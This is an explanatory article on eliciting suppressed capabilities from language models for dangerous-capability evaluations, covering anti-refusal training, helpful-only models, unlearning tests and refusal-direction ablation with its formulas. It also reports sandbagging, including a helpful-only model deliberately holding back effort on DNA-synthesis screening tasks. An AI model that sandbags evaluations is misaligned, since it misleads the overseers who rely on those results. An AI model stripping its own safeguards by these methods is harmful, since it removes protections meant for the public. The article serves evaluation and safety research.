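# Eliciting suppressed capabilities from language models without training data from the target domain

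## What is being recovered, and why there may be no examples of it

Capability elicitation is any procedure meant to make an AI model perform as well as it can. Evaluators use it on language models when they need to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. The subject being tested is called the target domain. The most direct way to elicit an ability is to train the model briefly on good worked answers from that domain and then test it. Often such answers are unavailable or should not be written. Evaluators must then use domain-agnostic elicitation, which requires no training examples from the target domain.

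Evaluations depend on elicitation because a test score reflects only what the model did under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, is an extreme case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model scored 0.0 on a set of long-form biology questions purely because it refused to answer them. After further training, it beat the expert human baseline on the same questions.

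Most gaps are less dramatic but still substantial. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ordinary techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, and picking the best of several answers, and compares the gains from elicitation to those from using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Results therefore depend a good deal on how hard an evaluator tried, which outsiders often cannot tell. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of the reports that developers publish with their models, found none that gave full details of the elicitation procedure for chemical and biological tests, and none that stated concretely what result would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

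### Hidden abilities and missing ones

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example, the task is translating single French words into English, and telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. If a reasonable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it, the paper calls the capability hidden from that evaluator.

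Under this definition, one successful prompt proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it lacks one, since the next prompt might work. The definition also considers only prompting, so it covers what a user could extract through a chat window or what a misaligned model could draw on by itself, but leaves out what someone with access to the weights could easily bring out or add by further training.

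For some purposes that definition is too narrow. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies a wider standard to models whose developers have tried to erase hazardous knowledge. The erasure has failed if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them using data that share little or no information with the erased knowledge. By this standard, a model can have an ability that no known prompt elicits. A suppressed capability is one that the model has in this wider sense but does not show by default. An absent capability is one that the model never acquired and would have to be taught.

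Suppression happens in several ways. The most common is refusal, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests and it declines questions it could answer. Another is unlearning, which is training applied after the main training run and meant to erase chosen knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict test of whether the knowledge is gone. Suppose developers want a model to unlearn that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 rather than 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true answer been 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information. If unlearning fails this test, it has only made the knowledge harder to access, and the capability is suppressed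 rather than absent.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below true ability on an evaluation. A developer may design a model to do this, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. A model may also do it strategically if it infers that a poor result would serve its goals. Sometimes a model underperforms because the prompt is bad, without anyone hiding anything. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

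Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and a missing one can start from identical scores. A model that gets 25% on a four-choice test may have unlearned the subject, may be sandbagging, or may never have learned it because its developers filtered the relevant texts out of the training data.

The cause of the suppression matters for the choice of method, because domain-agnostic elicitation assumes that whatever suppresses the ability in the target domain also operates somewhere the evaluator has data. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the safety organisation Redwood Research, frames this in terms of how concentrated the underperformance is. An aversion to harmful requests is probably spread across many subjects, so training against it in some of them should weaken it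 in the rest. Strategic sandbagging might be confined to the few tests that matter most, in which case general training would not affect it. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for ordinary refusal but much less safe for a model that underperforms selectively.

### The tools

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, processes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word-piece. The intermediate numbers are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training stops. An evaluator can therefore intervene either by training the weights further or by editing the activations as the model runs.

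Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. It uses prompts paired with good answers, called demonstrations, and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This method doesn't need demonstrators, but it still needs graders, and it has no good answers to reinforce if the model never produces one. Reinforcement learning on graded virology problems would still be training on the target domain, even without demonstrations.

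Either kind of training can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original weights frozen and add a small learned correction. Suppose one layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter replaces the full correction with the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so it trains only about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Elicitation therefore takes few resources, but the model may still learn something new, since even a small correction can hold some facts.

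Editing activations is safer in that respect. Łucki and colleagues note that those of their methods that don't change the weights can only recover knowledge the weights still contain.

### Why nobody may have the demonstrations

The first obstacle is that good demonstrations of a dangerous task are themselves dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when they built *The WMDP Benchmark*, a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They judged that collecting truly sensitive material would make attackers more capable, so they wrote questions about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge instead. They then had outside lawyers assess the publication against US export controls, and withheld 122 biology questions that turned out to contain sensitive information. A leaked file of worked answers showing how to carry out each step would be far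 more dangerous than these multiple-choice questions.

Experts are also scarce and expensive. The same test has 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Wallace and colleagues, who did assemble biology training data for gpt-oss at OpenAI, one of the richest developers, remark that building some of it took more expertise than a novice would be likely to have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise in highly specialised or classified areas.

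Secrecy makes examples even harder to get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that key evidence on biological risk is often classified. Developers also restrict access to their own results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a three-tier scheme that sorts information from biological safety tests into public, available only to trusted experts, and private. An outside evaluator may therefore know that suitable examples exist but be unable to obtain them.

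The last obstacle, which unlimited money and clearances would not remove, is that the model may be better at the task than anyone who could demonstrate it. Redwood Research thinks this may matter only when models are far ahead of people in general, because a person can spend a week preparing an action that a model generates in five minutes. But a model could surpass people at something narrow much sooner, such as recognising who writes an anonymous account from its style. It may also do best by methods no person would use. On one set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, and teaching an agent to work like a human could have made it worse. Mediocre demonstrations are a poor substitute, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a weaker model's answers often left performance well short of what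 the stronger model could do.

### Training can teach the ability it should reveal

Suppose an evaluator does obtain a thousand expert answers in virology and trains the model on them, and its score on a virology test rises from 30% to 60%. The model may have already known the material, or it may have learned it during this training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that the model could already reach more reliable, and warns that a gain in performance does not by itself show whether a new capability has appeared. This applies to both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The gains from biology training in the gpt-oss experiment are hard to interpret for this reason, as Wallace and colleagues attribute them partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology.

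Deeb and Roger call the problem "reteaching", and avoid it by controlling which facts the training contains. They choose facts that are little help in guessing one another, such as the years of different historical events. They then randomly split the supposedly unlearned facts into two groups, train on one and test on the other. If accuracy on the second group recovers, the facts must still have been in the weights. This design needs unusually clean data and still requires examples from the target domain. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions because some drew on the same piece of information. Łucki and colleagues also train on text that overlaps minimally with the hazardous subject, which leaves the model almost nothing relevant to learn. An evaluator who wants to know what a model already contains therefore has a scientific reason to use domain-agnostic elicitation, even when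 target-domain examples are plentiful.

One could instead measure how much the model learned from training. Donoway and colleagues propose the excess description length for this purpose. Before the model trains on each example, one records its loss, which is the negative log probability, in bits, that it assigns to the correct answer. The excess description length is the sum of these losses over all n examples, minus n times the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. It measures the predictive information that the model absorbed from training.

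An invented case shows how this separates the two possibilities. A model guessing among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question. If its loss drops to 0.2 after five examples and stays there for the other 95, it has absorbed 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits, about what it might take to tell it to start answering properly. If the loss falls steadily over all hundred examples, the total is about 90 bits, which looks much more like learning the subject. The calculation needs labelled examples from the target domain, so an evaluator without any cannot use it.

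However, Redwood Research points out that the less the training and test sets overlap, the more room a model has to sandbag only on the test. Also, if the evaluator is worried about a well-funded group that could download the weights and train on its own biology data, the ability that such training would add is part of the risk. Wallace and colleagues trained on biology for that reason. Domain-agnostic elicitation estimates the ability a model already has, so it does not give an upper limit on what somebody could build from it.

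### What still has to come from the target domain

A method that uses no target-domain data may still need harmful data. Anti-refusal training, which rewards or demonstrates complying with requests the model would normally refuse, requires harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues, for example, rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Collections of such prompts are easy to find. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000, with 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. An evaluator testing virology could train on a set like this with the biology prompts removed, but someone would also have to check the medicine and pharmacology prompts for overlap with biology. Redwood Research suggests including some dangerous tasks when training a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without refusing. If those tasks include the one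 being tested, the procedure is no longer domain-agnostic.

Even methods that need no training examples from the target domain still need test questions from it, because only virology questions can show whether a model can now do virology. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) describes the ideal test as realistic high-risk requests paired with expert answers, but this raises the same problems of hazard and cost. The toolkit instead uses an estimate, multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model complies with by its accuracy on a safer proxy test.

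The usual proxy is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test by Li and colleagues, which has 1,273 four-choice questions, so guessing gets 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They don't take a high score to mean that a model is dangerous, because it might be unable to turn that knowledge into a working plan. The conclusion from a low score holds only if the score is genuine, which elicitation is meant to check. To see whether harmless questions can substitute for hazardous ones, Li and colleagues also tested two models, before and after unlearning, on the 122 hazardous questions they had withheld, and got accuracies similar to those on the public set. This is decent evidence that the proxy works as a test of knowledge, but not that it measures laboratory skill.

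WMDP-Bio is also a poor test of refusal. Jiang and colleagues note that its questions are harmless by design. Łucki and colleagues score it by taking whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a model can get credit for knowing an answer it would have refused to write.

To compare methods, one needs to know how much of the suppressed ability each brings back. The recovery fraction is

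R = (elicited − default) / (ceiling − default)

where "default" is the score before elicitation, "elicited" the score after it, and "ceiling" the score the model is known to be capable of. Take an invented model that scored 70% before unlearning and 30% after it. If elicitation raises it to 60%, then R = (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75. If elicitation does nothing, R is 0.

Published figures do not always use this scale. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the example still scored 70% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 60/70, or 0.86. An attack that recovered nothing would still score 30/70, or 0.43.

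R becomes unstable when the ceiling and the default are close together. If the gap is four points, an error of two points in the elicited score changes R by 0.5. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology partly because the gap between their original and unlearned models was much smaller in computer security, and the results there were more volatile. Calculating R also requires a known ceiling, which an experimenter has only when the suppression was deliberate and the model's earlier or unlocked performance is on record. In a real evaluation, the evaluator does not know the ceiling and is trying to find it.

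## Training a model to stop refusing

Refusal is the easiest kind of suppression to notice, because the model states it openly in its answer. Its effect on a test score is also easy to work out. Suppose a fraction r of the answers are refusals, which earn nothing, and the model averages a on the questions it does answer. Its score s is then

s = (1 − r) × a

A model that refuses 30% of the questions and averages 60% on the others scores 42%. If it stopped refusing, it would score about 60%, assuming the refused questions are no harder than the rest. A model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its capabilities. Training against refusal cannot raise the score of a model that never refuses, even if many of its capabilities are suppressed in some other way.

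Evaluators lower r by testing a helpful-only model instead of the released one. To get one, they can save a copy from before refusal training, fine-tune the finished model on compliant answers, or use reinforcement learning that rewards only helpfulness. Which of these they can do depends mostly on their access.

### Three routes to a helpful-only model

A developer can run the dangerous-capability tests on a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from before the model learned to refuse. This takes almost no extra work, and because it involves no further training, it cannot teach the model the ability under test. But the checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned later. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse in the same broad phase of training in which it taught the model to reason at length and use tools.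 A checkpoint from before that phase would probably refuse less, but it would also be much worse at difficult problems, so its low scores could be falsely reassuring. Outsiders can do this only if the developer shares an early checkpoint.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the finished model on requests from outside the target domain that it would refuse, each paired with a compliant answer. Anyone with the weights and modest hardware can try it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

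The weak point of this method is that it needs example answers that are harmful by design, which someone has to write or generate with another model that doesn't refuse. As the model learns from these answers to comply, it may also learn to imitate their quality, so short, careless answers could lead the evaluator to underestimate what the model can do.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model trains on its own answers. Ordinary safety training rewards something like h − λv, where h is how well an answer does what the user asked, v is how badly it breaks the developer's safety policy, and λ is the weight given to violations. Helpful-only training sets λ to zero, so a refusal gets no reward and a useful answer to a harmful request gets full reward. The grader must score harmful replies rather than refuse to grade them.

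The training can work even if the model rarely complies at first. Suppose a model complies with a request once in 100 attempts on average. If training samples 16 attempts, the chance of at least one compliant answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Over many such requests, this produces enough compliant answers for training to start, and each success makes the next more likely.

Reinforcement learning takes much more computing power and expertise than fine-tuning on demonstrations, so it suits developers and well-funded groups that have the model's weights. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss partly because OpenAI's reinforcement learning system preserves the way a model reasons. The company describes the approach as highly effective. It had used the same approach shortly before to make a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools.

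### What it recovered in gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is a good test of how much this kind of training achieves, because the researchers applied it to a model with ordinary refusal training and then ran many different evaluations. They wanted to know whether someone could make the model dangerous after its release. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

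Wallace and colleagues first trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 117 billion weights, to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell to nearly 0%, and after mild tuning of the training settings it kept its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This matters because careless training could have made the model less capable as well as more willing to answer, and a low score on harmful tasks would then be weak evidence about the original model's abilities. But GPQA questions are harmless, so a good score on them doesn't prove that the model uses its full ability on harmful ones.

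The researchers then trained separate versions further for biology and for cybersecurity. The results below cover the released model's refusals on each kind of test and the performance of the most heavily trained versions.

| Test | Task | Refusals by the released model | Result after all further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biology | Answer open questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Nearly always | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
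| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that experts rarely write down | Not substantial | Below the expert consensus of 80% |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | Not substantial | Below the expert baseline of 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an unpublished protocol failed | Not substantial | Below the experts' 80th percentile of 36.4% |
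| Professional hacking challenges | Break into deliberately vulnerable software | None | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Cyber ranges | Carry out a multi-step intrusion in a simulated network | None | 0% without hints |

Anti-refusal training had much to recover only on the first test, where the released model scored 0.0 because r was close to 1. Biology training could not have raised that score while the model kept refusing, so the whole gain depended on ending refusals. OpenAI also reports that all the helpful-only variants of gpt-oss seemed able to put together information for all five stages, but they had web access, so it is unclear how much of the information was in the weights.

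The sources of the rest of the improvement in biology are harder to separate, because the later training run combined anti-refusal data with web browsing practice and biology datasets. Comparing that run with the separate anti-refusal version helps isolate the effect of anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing, which implies that the biology data contributed less. They built a dataset for the model's weakest skill by having OpenAI's o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find, but gpt-oss still fell short of the experts.

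An estimate of what an attacker could do with a model should include browsing, because attackers can use the web. But an answer found online doesn't show that the weights contained it, so an evaluator who wants to know what the weights contain should also report the anti-refusal-trained model's scores without browsing. The biology data creates a similar problem because it included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. Once a version of the model had been trained on them, evaluators could no longer use WMDP-Bio to measure what its weights had contained before.

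In cybersecurity, the refusal rate was zero from the start. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser, but it barely improved. It never tried to browse in 74% of its attempts, and found something helpful by browsing in only 4%. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and letting the model choose the best of several next steps each added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from mismanaging time limits, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches, not from a lack of security knowledge. The model had already had extensive general training in such tasks, and anti-refusal training could not have fixed these failures.

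OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. Daniel Kang and outside experts from METR, which tests AI models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, also reviewed the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, with changes including clearer reporting of refusals. When comparing gpt-oss with rival open models, the researchers got around the rivals' refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, and did no further training. They concede that they probably underestimated the rivals' worst case as a result.

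### Using it to compare training data

The same study used anti-refusal training as a control in a different experiment. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's o4-mini was trained without those cuts, so it saw about twice as much of that material. The two models do about equally well on general tests such as GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition. If the extra biology text mattered much, o4-mini should have done better on biology.

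Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and compared the two helpful-only versions, because a difference in scores between the released models might only have reflected how often each refused. The two versions performed similarly on the biology tests. The researchers concluded that cutting the data had brought no easy safety gain, and that an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

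The design is sound, but the conclusion should stay narrow. It rests on one pair of models, which may differ in many ways besides their biology data. A fact that appears in many documents will probably survive the removal of half the dataset. The researchers also say that restoring filtered documents might have raised gpt-oss's scores further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that never saw the relevant material.

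### What a harmless test leaves open

Most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study used harmless proxy questions. Suppose a released model and its helpful-only version both score 60% on such questions, and neither refuses any of them. The tie is evidence that the anti-refusal training did no great damage, but it is little evidence about whether the released model had suppressed capabilities. The two versions would also have tied if the training had failed completely.

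For this reason, an evaluator should report r for the released model on every test. Where r is near zero, the helpful-only score adds little. To show that the training worked, the evaluator needs to measure the refusal rate on a separate set of harmful requests before and after training. Some of those requests should come from the target domain, because a model that has learned to comply with requests about fraud or drugs may still refuse requests about virology. The evaluator can measure refusals without expert answers, so this check is possible even when nobody has demonstrations.

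A model that never refuses may still not be making a full effort. It can accept a request and then give a vague answer, leave out the difficult step, or make a deliberate mistake. A grader that rewards compliance without checking quality would give all of these responses full marks. Anti-refusal training acts on explicit refusals, and it has largely failed against models built to sandbag, which can answer every question incorrectly without refusing.

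### Helpful-only models in the evaluations of 2026

Developers now routinely use helpful-only models in testing, but not for every evaluation. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the testing report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic describes dividing its biological and chemical evaluations according to whether refusals would distort the results. It used an earlier, helpful-only version for automated tests on known biological weapons, expert red teaming (in which specialists probe for dangerous abilities), and uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a task). It used the final model for automated tests on designing new biological sequences, which that model did not refuse.

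This division is sensible, but it means that the scores in one risk assessment come from two different models. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare their performance but expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is probably right for two versions from the same training process, and running both on the harmless tests that neither refuses would be a fairly easy way to check. If the helpful-only version does worse on those tests, its scores on the harmful ones are probably too low.

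Small score differences between a helpful-only version and a released model would still be hard to interpret, because a change in the test software could produce a gap of three or four points. Anthropic updated the software that runs its virology multiple-choice test between two of its system cards. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old software and 0.55 under the new software, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59.

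Anthropic checked for leftover reluctance by having another Claude model grade 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the nine that scored above a low threshold. Eight of these came from the helpful-only version, just under 0.5% of its 1,700 transcripts. In six of the eight, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper attempt. In the other two, on a task about DNA-synthesis screening, it reasoned that for safety's sake it should not try too hard on the most harmful part.

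Anthropic argues that this had little effect on its conclusions because the model did not actually refuse, its answers did not seem materially worse, and several of the most important evaluations were harmless, so the problem should not arise in them. The first two points are somewhat reassuring, but the check could find only reluctance that showed in the transcript, and a researcher read only what the grading model had flagged. A count of refusals would also miss cases like the two DNA-screening ones.

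In a separate behavioural audit, with about 1,450 investigations of each version, the helpful-only version was still about as unlikely as Mythos 5 to take misaligned actions of its own accord. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It would say that an AI should not help with misuse and then help anyway. The training therefore seems to have made this model comply without removing its objections, which might resurface on a request that the model finds worse than the ones it trained on.

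Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports that an earlier helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It adds that some weaknesses the red teams complained about, such as overoptimistic plans and guesses presented as figures, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the final model. If so, the experts were judging a somewhat worse assistant than the one Anthropic released, and their ratings would be too low. The card is also inconsistent about which model took which test. One passage says every evaluation in the chapter used the final version, while another attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only one.

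Tests of political manipulation show more clearly why helpful-only models are useful. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, which did not show whether it was able to. The helpful-only version performed well below the level an autonomous operation would require, so in this case the refusal was not hiding a dangerous ability. Two months later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

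### Safeguards outside the weights

Helpful-only training changes the weights, but a commercial model may also have safeguards around it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that inspect a conversation and block or divert it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, however. Mythos 5.1 lacked some of Fable's outer safeguards but still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

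Safeguards outside the model can lower scores even on harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The weights were identical, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. Safeguards can also switch models partway through a test. When Fable 5's biology classifiers triggered, a Claude Opus model answered instead, so an evaluator using the public product could have recorded a different model's ability without seeing a refusal.

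These safeguards also change over time. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models vary hugely in how they refuse biology requests, and that scores changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes these changes as evidence that developers keep adjusting the systems around the models. An outside evaluator therefore needs the developer's help to test the weights alone. Anthropic says it gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Having both is much more useful because the evaluator can measure r directly and see how much of a low score it explains.

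## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations

An evaluator can also stop a model from refusing without further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) introduced the technique. The paper found that a model's activations differ consistently between requests it refuses and requests it accepts. It called this difference the refusal direction, and showed that erasing it while the model runs makes the model answer most of the requests it used to refuse. Computing the direction takes a few hundred requests and no answers, so nobody has to write a harmful demonstration. People who publish edited versions of open models call the technique "abliteration".

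### Finding and erasing the direction

For every token (a word or word-piece) in the text, a model keeps a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, so the list is a running total, known as the residual stream. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

To find the refusal direction, one runs the model on some requests it refuses and some it accepts, records the activations at the same layer and position each time, and subtracts one average from the other:

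r = mean(refused) − mean(accepted)

Here r is a list of numbers, not the refusal rate of the previous section. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way and has length 1. Direction ablation then removes the part of each activation x that lies along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

The product r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with x = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂·x = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from x and leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing remains along r̂, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, because otherwise a later layer could add the direction back.

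A one-time edit of the weights has the same effect. Every grid of weights W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − r̂ (r̂ᵀW)

This applies the same subtraction to each column of W. A column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), as above. If no contribution has a component along r̂, neither does the running total. The edited model therefore behaves exactly like the original under ablation, and it runs in ordinary software.

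### Choosing the direction and the prompts

Each layer and token position gives a different r, so one has to choose. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and recorded activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Llama-3 8B has five such tokens and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidates. They tried each candidate on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one whose ablation made refusal least likely, subject to three conditions:

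- Adding r to the activations had to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests almost unchanged (a KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, below 0.1).
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since a direction near the output might merely block the words with which refusals begin.

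For Llama-3 8B they ended up with layer 12. The search took about an hour for the largest models, which have 72 billion weights.

The requests used to find the refusal direction don't have to come from the target domain. An activation reflects a request's topic and wording as well as whether the model is about to refuse. Averaging over varied requests cancels much of what is specific to each one and keeps what the refused requests have in common. An evaluator testing virology capabilities can therefore use requests about fraud, burglary and stalking, as long as the model refuses virology requests by the same mechanism.

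Arditi and colleagues kept individual requests from appearing in both their training and test sets, but the subjects overlapped, so their results are only indirect evidence that a refusal direction works on subjects it wasn't computed from. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They computed a refusal direction for Llama-3.1-8B from a general collection of safety prompts, and removed the answer options from the WMDP questions on biology, chemistry and computer security so that the model had to answer in its own words. On questions it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the general direction (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The similarity was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for openly harmful ones. The general direction was therefore active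 on hazardous science questions, though much less than on openly harmful requests.

A varied set of prompts also seems to work better than a narrow one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed directions from 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests for professional advice and of questions too vague to answer. A direction from a mixture of all 11 reversed 87% of refusals in Qwen-7B, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. Directions from single kinds mostly did far worse, and one from general safety prompts reversed only 2% to 14%. This range seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The mixture also contained every kind of refusal in the test, so its success doesn't show that a direction works on kinds left out of the mixture.

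### What it recovered in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They gave the models 100 harmful requests in ten categories, checked each reply for stock refusal phrases, and used a separate classifier to detect harmful content. Ablation sharply reduced refusals across the set. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

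The gap between 1% and 15% is partly due to replies that comply without being harmful. When asked how to make a bomb, Gemma 7B suggested baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly a recipe for a bath bomb. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have scored that reply as successful elicitation.

On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 23% when it had its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, which tell it to be safe. Without the system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 80%. The three Qwen models stayed between 75% and 84% with or without a system prompt. Evaluators should therefore remove any system prompt before concluding that ablation has failed.

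Removing the direction barely changed general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, no model lost more than 2.0 points. The largest drop on any other test was 6.3 points, for Qwen 7B on school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was the only test on which every model scored lower, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

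Later measurements also show little change on short tests of knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six newer models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The largest change after ablation was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6% in Qwen3-32B. Ablating a random direction left that model at 74.8%, so the small loss probably came from ablating the refusal direction in particular.

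### One direction or several

Later work has challenged the claim in the 2024 paper's title that a single direction mediates refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They kept the model's weights frozen and repeatedly adjusted a direction until ablating it produced answers to harmful requests, adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions in which every combination with non-negative coefficients also controlled refusal. The combinations of each such set form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the least effective combinations became less effective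 as dimensions were added.

Two perpendicular directions could still reflect the same mechanism, because ablating one often weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that ablating either direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They still found several directions that met this requirement. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the single direction computed from averages.

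This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component, but an evaluator needs to ablate only one direction if any one of several makes the model comply. The researchers generated the search's target answers by ablating the averaged direction, so the search may have favoured directions with similar effects.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) measures how much refusal remains after one direction is removed, which is the important quantity for elicitation. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 1% of harmful requests before editing, 65% after ablation of the averaged direction, and 96% after ablation of five directions found by a newer method. The figures for Qwen3-1.7B were 20%, 80% and 94%. Removing random directions had no effect on the larger models but raised compliance in the smallest from 22% to 45%, so a small model may stop refusing merely because the edit has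 disrupted it.

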